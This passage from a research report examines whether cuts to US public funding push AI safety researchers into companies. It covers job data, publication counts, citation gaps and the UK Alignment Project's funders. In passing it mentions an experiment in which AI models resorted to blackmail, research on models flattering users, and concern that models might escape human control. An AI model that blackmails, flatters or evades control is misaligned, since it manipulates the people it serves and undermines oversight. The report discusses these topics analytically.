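The Census data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the data of Miserocchi and colleagues end in 2023. More recent figures on new graduates look better for universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada:

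| First job of new AI PhDs | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Industry's share fell from 77% to 65% in two years, even though companies hired slightly more people, because almost all the additional graduates went to universities. Stanford HAI regards this as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain, and it is certainly a reason not to assume that the earlier trend will continue.

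But the academic jobs probably include many postdocs, who are the most likely to join a large firm after publishing a successful paper. Some of the 66 extra graduates who chose academia may only have postponed the move to a company. If the 2025 cuts pushed anyone out of academia, postdocs should be among the first to leave. The figures for 2025 and 2026 will be more informative than any available now.

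A 65% share going to industry is not unusual compared with other subjects. The Hechinger Report found that nearly 70% of all new doctorate holders leave higher education, though its figure excludes some groups and is not strictly comparable. AI differs from other subjects more in how much companies pay than in how many graduates leave.

Few professors leave for companies in any one year. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada. Of the faculty losses they reported for 2025, 39% were retirements, 38% were moves to other academic jobs and 7.5% were moves to industry. If the average department lost two or three people, roughly 16 to 25 left for industry across the 109 departments that answered. The survey may miss professors who go to a company on leave, since the university can still list them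 as faculty.

The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025, and the number of full professors by 5.4%. It was the first year since at least 2020 in which every tenure-track rank shrank. Retirements that departments did not replace can explain more of this decline than departures to companies can. When departments failed to fill jobs they had advertised, the most common reason was that candidates turned down their offers, which suggests that a lack of money was not the main obstacle. The survey does not show whether those candidates chose a company or another university, and it provides little information about jobs that departments never advertised.

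About 70% of the researchers in the Census study who left for industry were still there five years later. The other 30% include people who returned to universities and perhaps some who moved abroad or stopped working. In 2025, 55 new computing faculty, or 13%, came from industry. Most took teaching or other posts outside the tenure track, so they were probably less likely to start their own research groups.

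Little direct evidence exists yet on what researchers have done since the cuts began. The Association of American Universities describes a study of young American scientists, some of whom intend to leave academia or the country. Intentions are a poor guide to actual moves, especially when people answer during a crisis.

### What this means for safety researchers

None of these studies separates safety researchers from other AI researchers. The six firms in Miserocchi and colleagues' study include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Safety researchers may care less about pay than other AI researchers, but they have a stronger reason than most to want access to the newest models. The fall in their papers after a move may also be smaller, because companies let them publish some of their work.

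The best-known moves in AI follow the general pattern. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto sold a start-up to Google and joined the company with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and then Safe Superintelligence, while Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton could probably win grants more easily than almost any other researcher, so a shortage of public money is unlikely to explain his move.

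Careers in safety research are more varied than a one-way flow from universities to companies:

- **To a company:** Sam Bowman went from New York University to Anthropic, where he worked on alignment.
- **To a company and back:** Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, and returned about two years later. David Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic before going back to the University of Toronto.
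- **To a nonprofit:** Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models.

The Census method would probably record Aaronson as leaving and then returning, and would count Steinhardt as moving to industry if Transluce became his main employer. A survey of departments might record neither as a departure. All these moves began before 2025, so that year's cuts cannot have caused them. The people who made them are also prominent and have plenty of choices, unlike a postdoc whose contract is about to end.

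The Census rates give a rough idea of how many departures to expect without any cuts. Of the 131 university researchers in McAleese's count, four or five would leave for industry each year at the overall rate of 3.4%, or eight or nine at the rate for people under 40. If the cuts increased departures by half, perhaps two to four more people would leave each year. That increase is too small to tell apart from ordinary variation by counting departures, so any test has to compare researchers who lost funding with similar ones who kept it.

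## What earlier federal funding cuts did to university researchers

Economists have compared researchers who lost federal funding with similar researchers who kept it. These studies cover only cuts and delays before 2018, mostly outside AI. They found that losing federal funding drives junior researchers out of university jobs and moves projects toward private funders. There is much less evidence that it sends researchers to established companies.

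### Sudden cuts in narrow fields

Agencies may cut a field's funding because it is running out of ideas, and researchers may leave it for the same reason. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for cuts that had little to do with the science. They used the federal government's catalogue of funding programmes, which divides research into narrow areas such as cardiovascular diseases. They found 61 programmes whose total funding had been fairly steady for two years, fell by at least 40% in the next, and later recovered. Such cuts often happen because Congress or an agency gives one programme more money and takes it from others.

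They combined these cuts with payroll records from 22 universities, covering everyone paid from a research grant between 2001 and 2017, including students and support staff. They linked these people to tax records, patents and biomedical papers. The cuts affected about 1,300 people, who had received more than half of their funding from one of the 61 programmes. Another 16,700 people, whose programmes never had such a cut, were the comparison group.

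The method, called an event study, follows both groups from five years before a cut to five years after it. If the cut caused a change, the groups should follow similar trends before it and diverge afterwards, and for most outcomes they did. The comparison also accounts for anything that affected a whole department in a given year, such as a hiring freeze.

On average, a cut halved a programme's funding, which recovered in less than three years. But the federal funding of people who had relied on the programme fell by 28% and stayed lower, perhaps because students had moved to other projects by the time the money came back. People whose grants were at least two years old were more likely to need a new award in the year of the cut, so they lost 39% of their federal funding, compared with 20% for those with newer grants.

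| Outcome, per person per year | Average | Effect of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.30 | Down 15% |
| Papers on basic research | 0.085 | Down 26% |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech firm | 0.23% | Down about 80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | Roughly doubled |

The last two effects are large percentages of very small numbers. Among 1,000 people, a cut meant about two fewer high-tech founders a year and two or three more inventors. The overall fall in papers is the least secure result, because it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for people in the same department or programme having similar outcomes. The falls in basic research, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals remain significant.

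Babina and colleagues think patents rose after the cuts because private funders replaced some of the federal money and wanted to own the results. If the cuts had only left researchers with fewer resources, patents should have fallen too. Total funding fell by only 14%, half as much as federal funding, and it rose by 29% in fields where private money was already common, although the 29% estimate is imprecise. Over 40% of company-owned patents went to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

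A federal grant normally leaves a university free to use the results of its research. A contract between NYU's medical school and an unnamed company gave the company ownership of the results and treated information about them as confidential. Universities usually keep the right to publish under such contracts, but the company can first remove information it considers proprietary. If a paper is about flaws in the company's own AI model, that information could include the main finding.

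### Where people went

After a cut, people were about 15 percentage points less likely to work at an American university, compared with an average of 50%. The average is low because many were students who left when they graduated. They became more likely to join young firms in general, but less likely to join young high-tech firms. Their earnings did not change significantly. Babina and colleagues also looked at jobs with older firms, which bear most directly on whether cuts send people to large companies. They found "no consistent effects", but report this only in a footnote, without figures.

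*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer picture of where people go. It examines late payments by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH's main research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, after which a professor can apply to renew it. Even when the NIH approves the renewal, the money sometimes arrives late. Tham and colleagues compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days with laboratories that had no gap. Every laboratory in the study had won its renewal, so the comparison is not between successful and unsuccessful scientists.

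In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap immediately made people 5 percentage points less likely to work at an American university and 2 points more likely to work in industry, which again includes government and nonprofits. But people were also leaving universities from laboratories without a gap, and within about two years just as many of them had left. By then, people who had experienced a gap were 2 points less likely to be in industry, so the gap had made some people leave universities sooner without increasing the number who ended up in industry.

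The lasting effect of the cuts was a rise in the share of people who stopped working in the United States, by 3 percentage points overall and by 6 points among graduate students and postdocs. About 70% of the extra departures among students and postdocs were people who left the country, and nearly all of them published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their peers, which is hard to reconcile with a move to well-paid company jobs. Faculty and people in laboratories with more than one R01 grant were largely unaffected.

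This is the best evidence against the claim that lost grants push researchers into companies. But it comes from biomedicine, where postdocs who lost funding between 2005 and 2018 had much weaker job offers than AI researchers now get.

### Whether the source of money matters

An earlier paper by the same team, *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), gives the claim more support. It examines what happens when more of a researcher's funding is federal and less is private, while the total stays the same. Simply comparing federally funded researchers with company-funded ones could mislead, because someone who wants a company job may seek company money in the first place. The team therefore used the national budget of each programme as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changed a researcher's federal funding for reasons unrelated to that researcher.

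For a researcher who studies heart disease and strokes, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Add up the researcher's past federal grants by programme. Suppose 70% came from a heart programme and 30% from a stroke programme.
2. Look up how the programmes' national budgets changed. Suppose the heart budget fell by 20% and the stroke budget rose by 10%.
3. Average the two changes using the researcher's own percentages, which gives a fall of 11%. (The paper uses logarithms, which give nearly the same answer.)
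4. Do this for everyone, and use the results to predict how the federal share of each person's funding will change.
5. Test whether the predicted changes are followed by different careers, comparing colleagues in the same department and year.

The heart budget affects everyone in the field, so it says little about any one researcher's talent or ambitions.

The average researcher received 82% of their funding from the federal government. Raising that share by a tenth, or about 8 percentage points, reduced the chance of working for an established firm within three years by 4.3 points, from an average of 55%. It raised the chance of working at a university by 1.3 points, from an average of 83%. An established firm here means any employer at least five years old that is not a university.

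The two averages add up to more than 100% because people can have two jobs at once or change jobs within the three years. Among faculty, 95% worked at a university and 52% at an established firm, so nearly half must have done both. Much of the effect on faculty could therefore come from second jobs. The federal share had no measurable effect on whether faculty worked at a university, which undermines the paper's suggestion that losing federal money leads them to leave academia.

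For graduate students and postdocs, the estimated effect on joining an established firm was close to zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. This result fits poorly with the claim about AI safety, because junior researchers are the most exposed to a lost grant and the most likely to join a technology company. The engineering results fit the claim better, since a higher federal share made people in that field much more likely to work at a university and less likely to work for an established firm.

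The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because the 2020 paper isolates the effect of where the money comes from, while the 2023 paper measures the full effect of a cut, including having less to spend. But the evidence for a link to established firms is weak if the link disappears when the same team uses a different method.

### How much movement a cut could explain

These estimates allow a rough calculation for AI safety. Suppose that a typical cut from the 2023 paper hit all 131 university researchers in McAleese's count:

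1. The cut halves the funding of their programmes and reduces the federal share of their own funding by 4.1 points.
2. By the 2020 estimate, each point lost raises the chance of working for an established firm within three years by about 0.53 points.
3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of 2.2 points, or about three of the 131 people.

About 13 of them would leave for industry over three years anyway, at the 3.4% annual rate in the Census data, so the cut would explain about three of 16 moves. But NSF's planned cut to computing in 2026 was probably between 5% and 17%, not 50%. If the effect is proportional to the size of the cut, the planned cut would explain at most one move in 14.

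The 2023 paper's estimate for university jobs gives much larger numbers, because it counts everyone who leaves a university, wherever they go.

| Size of cut | Extra people working for established firms | Fewer people working at US universities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 20 |
| 17% | 1 | 7 |
| 5% | Fewer than 1 | 2 |

If all seven people in the middle row joined AI companies, a 17% cut would increase departures to industry by about half. If they followed the pattern that Tham and colleagues found, few or none would be extra recruits for companies, because some would have joined a company later anyway and others would leave the country or stop working.

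The same method shows that public funding can explain little of the longer trend. Industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. By the 2020 estimate, the federal share of researchers' funding would have had to fall by about 38 points, from 82% to 44%, to cause a rise that large, and it did not fall by nearly that much.

### Differences between these researchers and AI safety researchers

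The biggest difference is pay, which makes a safety researcher who loses a grant today far more likely to move to a company than a biologist who lost one in 2010. But company salaries also attract researchers whose grants are secure, so a cut may mostly speed up moves that would have happened within a few years anyway, as the NIH delays did.

The recent cuts are also broader. When a single programme lost half its money, its researchers could apply to others. In 2026 every NSF directorate made fewer awards, so a computing professor had fewer alternatives and more competitors. A lasting cut would presumably also do more damage than a temporary one. The closest precedent in computing is from 2004, when DARPA decided to cut its funding for university computer science by 43%, from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina and colleagues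 mention this cut as background but do not trace what happened to the people it affected.

Private money may do less harm to independence in AI safety than in the fields the study covered. The study counts both companies and nonprofits as private funders, but its explanation for the extra patents depends on funders wanting to own the results, which Coefficient Giving and similar charities generally do not. A professor who replaces an NSF grant with a charitable one might publish as openly as before, but one who signs a contract with an AI company might not.

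Many safety groups depend on one large award, like the laboratories with a single R01. A second grant from any source should protect them, but only if it arrives in time. Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps of one to three months did about as much damage as longer ones. If a funder takes six months to replace a lost grant, the project may survive, but the postdoc may already have left.

### Whether companies also lose

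Cuts could also shrink safety research at companies, because companies rely on universities to train people. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied American listed companies from 1980 to 2015 in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*. They used changes in research budgets that depended on the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees in charge, because those changes should have little to do with what companies were inventing.

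They separated the effects of universities' papers, patents and doctoral graduates. Papers alone had little effect on companies' research. A one-standard-deviation increase in university patents relevant to a company reduced the company's own patents by about 51% and its papers by 33%, probably because start-ups used the university inventions to compete with it. The same increase in relevant doctoral dissertations raised the company's patents by about 53%, its papers by 22% and its employment of established scientists by 9%. Companies at the technological frontier gained more from trained people than other companies did.

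This fits some of the history of AI. Anyone could read the AlexNet paper, but Google also hired its authors, Hinton and his two students. If companies benefit mainly from hiring researchers, a cut in doctoral places should eventually slow the companies' research. Economists quoted by the Association of American Universities predict the same for private-sector innovation generally.

The effect on AI safety may be weaker. The data end in 2015 and cover only listed companies, so they include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Frontier AI companies can also recruit abroad, and Anthropic's fellowship takes people without doctorates and trains them in months. Papers may be more useful to AI companies than they were to the average listed company, since an AI company can often reproduce a published method within weeks.

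Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argue in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that American companies set up laboratories in the 1920s to compensate for universities that were behind the scientific frontier. An AI company that needs better ways to control its models has a similar reason to develop them itself if universities can't. Funding cuts could therefore increase companies' share of safety research even if no professors changed jobs, and a shortage of trained people could later reduce the total amount. But companies would have much less reason to replace university research that tests their own safety claims.

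### What researchers have done since 2025

Most evidence on the current cuts comes from surveys and interviews rather than job records, and most of it is from biomedicine. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. The survey took place in March 2025, when the cuts had just begun and few people had had time to act on their plans (Harvard Gazette, *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*, 2026).

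A year later, The Boston Globe (2026) asked nearly 4,000 scientists with NIH funding what the cuts had done, and 367 replied. A third had laid off workers, and most had delayed hiring. More than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad, which fits what Tham and colleagues found. Over two-thirds were advising students to consider careers outside academia. About 9% of the scientists responded, so the survey probably overrepresents people whose laboratories had suffered. All the respondents worked in Massachusetts, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*.

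Experts told Healthcare Brew (2026) that researchers were looking for jobs in the private sector and abroad, but gave no numbers.

*Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article from August 2026, describes professors who were staying at their universities and looking for other money. Deng interviewed Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin. Stone still applies to NSF but is increasingly approaching foundations and companies such as Lockheed Martin and Honda. One study he wants to fund would examine how self-driving cars in one fleet could learn from each other's mistakes. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* describes the same pattern of professors replacing part of their federal funding with private money. This changes who pays for the research, and perhaps who influences it,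 but the professor is still counted as a university researcher in job data.

Other professors are letting their groups shrink. Bradley Moore, an oceanographer at the University of California, San Diego, let his team fall from 18 people to 12 and took on one new postdoc instead of the usual four. Deng also reports that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the second large fall in a row. The same percentage fall would mean about three fewer doctoral places for safety groups.

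None of this shows that safety researchers moved to companies because they lost public grants. Economists could test this by linking payroll records from 2025 and 2026 to later tax records, as they did for the earlier cuts. Because universities have so few safety researchers, economists would probably have to study computer science as a whole. They would also need several years of job records to distinguish a lasting shift from moves that would have happened later anyway.

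## Who writes the AI safety papers

Papers usually list their authors' employers and appear within months, so they show where researchers work sooner than job records, which take years to reach economists. University researchers write most of the published research on AI safety, but the most cited papers come from a few companies. Neither group publishes much about how AI products affect people once the products are in use.

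### Eleven institutions and 9,439 papers

The most detailed comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). "Google DeepMind" here includes the rest of Google. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free research database. OpenAlex contains nothing by Anthropic, so the team took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, including blog posts, from the companies' websites.

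They then picked out the papers on safety and reliability:

1. They searched titles and abstracts for about two dozen words, such as "alignment", "bias", "robustness" and "evaluation". This roughly halved the collection.
2. An OpenAI language model judged from the title and abstract whether each remaining paper really belonged. This left 1,178 of the original 9,439.
3. A model put each of those papers into one of eight categories, such as alignment, interpretability or privacy and security, and gave its reasons.

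The team gave the model broad definitions. Alignment included making a system functional and helpful as well as harmless, and testing included ordinary performance benchmarks. A paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions more closely could therefore count as safety research. The team also names different OpenAI models in different places, which would make the sorting hard to repeat exactly.

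The universities had 795 safety papers and the companies 383. Many of these papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. Each author counted for only one employer, even someone like Kasirzadeh who has two. This gave the universities 438 papers and the companies 255, so the ratio of university to company papers fell from about 2.1 to about 1.7. The total also fell by two-fifths, probably because many co-authors worked somewhere other than these 11 institutions.

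Safety research made up 17% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. But companies may be more willing to publish safety research than research that would help a competitor build a better model.

Six leading universities are also a small sample of academic research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a set of tables covering 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author. It uses a broader definition and is not restricted to generative AI. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley together have 1,955 articles, at most 17% of the American total, while Google, Microsoft and Meta have 813. Roughly 9,000 articles came from everyone else. Some of these came from nonprofits, government laboratories or other companies, but most probably came from other universities. Universities therefore probably lead companies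 in number of articles by much more than two to one.

### Why company papers attract more citations

Strauss and colleagues give citation totals for all generative AI papers, with credit divided among authors. The companies' 1,527 papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78. The universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, an average of 22. The average company paper had about three and a half times as many citations as the average university paper. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

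| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |

Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world, yet its papers did barely better than the University of Washington's. The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for safety articles show a similar pattern. Google averaged 200 citations per article and Microsoft 100, but Carnegie Mellon averaged 90, Stanford 71, Meta 70, Amazon 59 and IBM 45. Google and a few developers of famous models have the advantage, so working at a company does not seem to be enough.

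A few papers can also dominate these averages. The data omit the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by 73% and the average for all five companies from 78 to 87.

Some of the difference may be due to quality, since these companies hire excellent researchers and give them a lot of computing power. But researchers who experiment on a well-known model normally cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not the paper is good, and only the company that built the model can write that paper. Companies can also choose to publish only their strongest results, while a doctoral student usually has to publish something to graduate.

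Strauss and colleagues checked whether company papers are cited more because they cover more popular subjects. After they accounted for topic, a company paper still had up to a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with no more than 2% for a university paper. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which could still reflect quality, fame or access. Citations are also a poor measure of outside scrutiny. A study showing that one company's safety test was faulty could be very important to regulators and still attract few citations.

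### What each side studies

The companies' safety papers are mainly about alignment and testing models before release, and research on both has grown quickly. Universities also study these subjects, and they do most of the research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants of different races differently.

Strauss and colleagues looked for research on harms in use by searching all the generative AI papers for words related to particular risks and settings. They found 217 university papers (6% of the university total) and 67 company papers (4% of the company total). Universities wrote more papers overall, so the rates in the last two columns are a fairer comparison than the counts.

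| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
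| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote proportionally less about medicine and misinformation, but twice as much about factual and coding errors. The two groups were about equal on the remaining subjects, except finance.

Keyword counts like these are crude. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety, and the rest presumably included papers on using language models to analyse markets. A study of teenagers who fall in love with chatbots might contain none of the search words. The sorting into eight categories was also crude, because each paper could go into only one. Some company research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was counted under alignment, so the companies look less interested in harms in use than they are.

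### Commercial incentives and other explanations

Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. A company that studies the harm its product does may produce evidence that a plaintiff, regulator or competitor could use against it. They cite nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers, while the five companies published about two papers on copyright.

But nobody was suing the six universities over training data, and they published only three such papers. If incentives were the main reason for neglecting harms in use, universities should have studied those harms far more than companies did. The actual difference is small, 6% compared with 4%.

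Lack of data is a better explanation for the universities. Companies have the logs of what people ask their models and how the models respond, and professors generally do not. Together with the companies' reasons not to publish, this explains much of the gap. It doesn't explain why the universities wrote only 16 papers on flattery, persuasion and addiction combined, since anyone with a paid account can test whether a chatbot flatters its users.

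Research habits probably matter too. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro analysed 2,182 safety papers from ten major conferences, most of them with no apparent connection to a frontier company. They found that 94% relied on automated measurements, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Among AI ethics papers, the figures were 69%, 5% and 5%. A benchmark is cheaper than a study of real users and within days produces a number that reviewers can easily compare with earlier ones.

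Silva and Oduro are particularly concerned with race. None of the safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract, and only eight mentioned race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions class most research on social bias as ethics. Their finding that 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups is less open to this objection, although they did not count catastrophic risk on its own as such a harm.

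Strauss and colleagues also point to the influence of people who worry about existential risk. Someone who expects future models to escape human control has good reason to study alignment before release, even without a commercial motive. Companies also have a commercial reason to study it, since methods that make a chatbot follow its developer's intentions also make it more useful to customers. Readers therefore cannot tell from the number of alignment papers which motive matters more.

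A better test would look for subjects that companies have reason to avoid and see whether universities study them instead. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what each company stood to gain from each approach. They identified three approaches that companies might neglect:

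- **Model organisms:** models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.
- **Multi-agent safety:** the risks that arise when AI systems interact.
- **Safety by design:** new kinds of system that are safe because of how they work, perhaps with mathematical proof.

According to a reader's comment on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, companies have published little on model organisms partly because the evidence might encourage regulation. Universities don't have that worry, but they have not filled the gap at the main conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an online analysis of 2,328 safety papers accepted at three conferences from 2019 to 2026, found only five on model organisms and 45 on multi-agent safety. Anthropic would have had the same reason to be wary as other companies, but it let its fellows publish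 the experiment in which models resorted to blackmail.

Incentives probably affect what companies publish about bias, misinformation and their own products' failures. But missing data and the habits of machine learning research seem to be more important causes of the larger gap, which also exists in university research.

### More safety papers, mostly from outside the safety organisations

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 0.5% and 6.4% of the papers accepted by the ten conferences. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, when the conferences accepted 1,213 papers on ethics. The number of safety papers kept growing in 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers three of the conferences and found 744 safety papers in 2025 and 999 in 2026, even though that year's NeurIPS, the third conference, had not yet taken place.

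Both counts relied on language models to read titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat part of the work, and it agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about whether to include a paper as safety or ethics. The definition of safety affects the count more than the choice of model does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,874 papers purely on safety at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. That is 692 more than Silva and Oduro found, although Roytburg and Miller's data did not yet include the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences. Their definition covered more work on robustness and on explaining models' decisions.

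*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also breaks the papers down by organisation. Google DeepMind appears on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together they account for at most 10% of the total, or about 11% after allowing for the tenth of affiliations that the analysis probably missed, so the three companies with the most prominent safety teams clearly do not write most of the conference papers. Other companies, such as Microsoft and Alibaba, also publish safety research, so the remaining papers did not all come from universities.

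Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a safety organisation or funder that the analysis tracked, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Many of the newcomers appear to write only one such paper. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose work was all on safety, but only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper in the data. McAleese's headcount evidently leaves out many people who work on safety some of the time, often at universities.

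These figures cover nonprofits less well. Nonprofits were the largest employers in McAleese's count, but Strauss and colleagues included none, and counts of conference papers leave out the reports and blog posts where nonprofits publish much of their work. MATS still led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation tracked, partly because the analysis credits a fellowship programme even when the programme appears only in the acknowledgments.

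Joint papers create another difficulty. Google DeepMind led only 42 of the 107 papers on which it appears, so its employees were usually helping with research led by others. Such collaboration may be more common in safety research than in AI research generally. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, found that papers with both academic and industry authors were only 23 to 37% as common as they would be if authors teamed up at random. Working with a company can give a university group access to its models and expertise, but it may also give the company a say in what the group publishes.

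The subjects of the new papers matter as much as their number for outside scrutiny. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72% of the papers that Silva and Oduro analysed. Auditing and third-party evaluation accounted for 13 papers out of 2,182. Universities have greatly increased their safety research without doing much more to check particular companies' claims. Some of the research could still help auditors, who need methods for attacking a model or examining its internal workings.

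This growth does not show that the public cuts were harmless. Conference papers accepted in 2026 often come from students who enrolled and grants that began before 2025. If smaller doctoral intakes reduce the number of papers, the effect should appear from about 2027, though growth elsewhere could easily hide it.

Stanford HAI counts papers on responsible AI, a category that includes privacy and fairness as well as safety. Its total rose from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025, but the number from the United States fell from 788 to 394, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Funding cuts that began in 2025 could not have halved American output so quickly. Part of the change may come from how Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries, though other data also show rapid growth in Chinese research.

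### What companies do not publish

These counts cover only what companies choose to release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the article as saying that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

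An embargo on a new method for training models mostly protects Google's commercial position, but other restrictions reported by the Financial Times would affect scrutiny directly. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*, DeepMind replied that the rules let researchers know early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

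Strauss and colleagues counted far fewer generative AI papers from DeepMind in 2024 than in 2023, which is consistent with its publication embargo. But the counts also fell for Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no such embargo, so some of the decline is probably due to recent papers missing from the database.

Companies may restrict their safety papers less than their other papers. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Finke had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that frontier companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If a company publishes half of its safety research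 and a tenth of its capabilities research, its publications will make safety look five times as large relative to capabilities as it is.

Finke reports that the safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more difficulty than others getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but it fits the job data, in which researchers published far fewer papers after moving to a company. Some company safety work would never become a paper anyway. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that technology companies would say safety is built into their ordinary work.

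## The UK's Alignment Project and its company and charity funders

A university researcher who loses a public grant can stay at the university if another funder replaces the money. In AI safety, that funder could be a charity, an AI company or a foreign government. All three contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. Charities give far more outside this fund than through it, but much of that money goes to nonprofits rather than universities. Several of the main donors have also invested in the companies whose models safety researchers study.

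### Who pays into the Alignment Project

The fund started with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 it had new backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, and the total had reached £27 million, or about $36 million. Few contributors have announced how much they gave.

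| Contributor | Announced contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Canada | Up to C$1 million, for Canadian research |
| Anthropic | No amount announced |
| Microsoft | No amount announced |

Anthropic has backed the fund from the start, and its contribution includes computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Google DeepMind does not contribute. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft is one in OpenAI, so both also have an interest in what researchers learn about those companies' models. OpenAI's grant is about a fifth of the £27 million. The announced amounts are too incomplete to show how much of the rest comes from taxpayers.

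OpenAI joined the project late. In November 2025 Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that his team had about 100 very promising proposals and needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. The new backers added £12 million, but the fund supported only 60 projects, at an average of £450,000 each. Irving's figures imply about £300,000 per proposal, so either the budgets grew or he never expected to fund all of them.

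### How a project gets money

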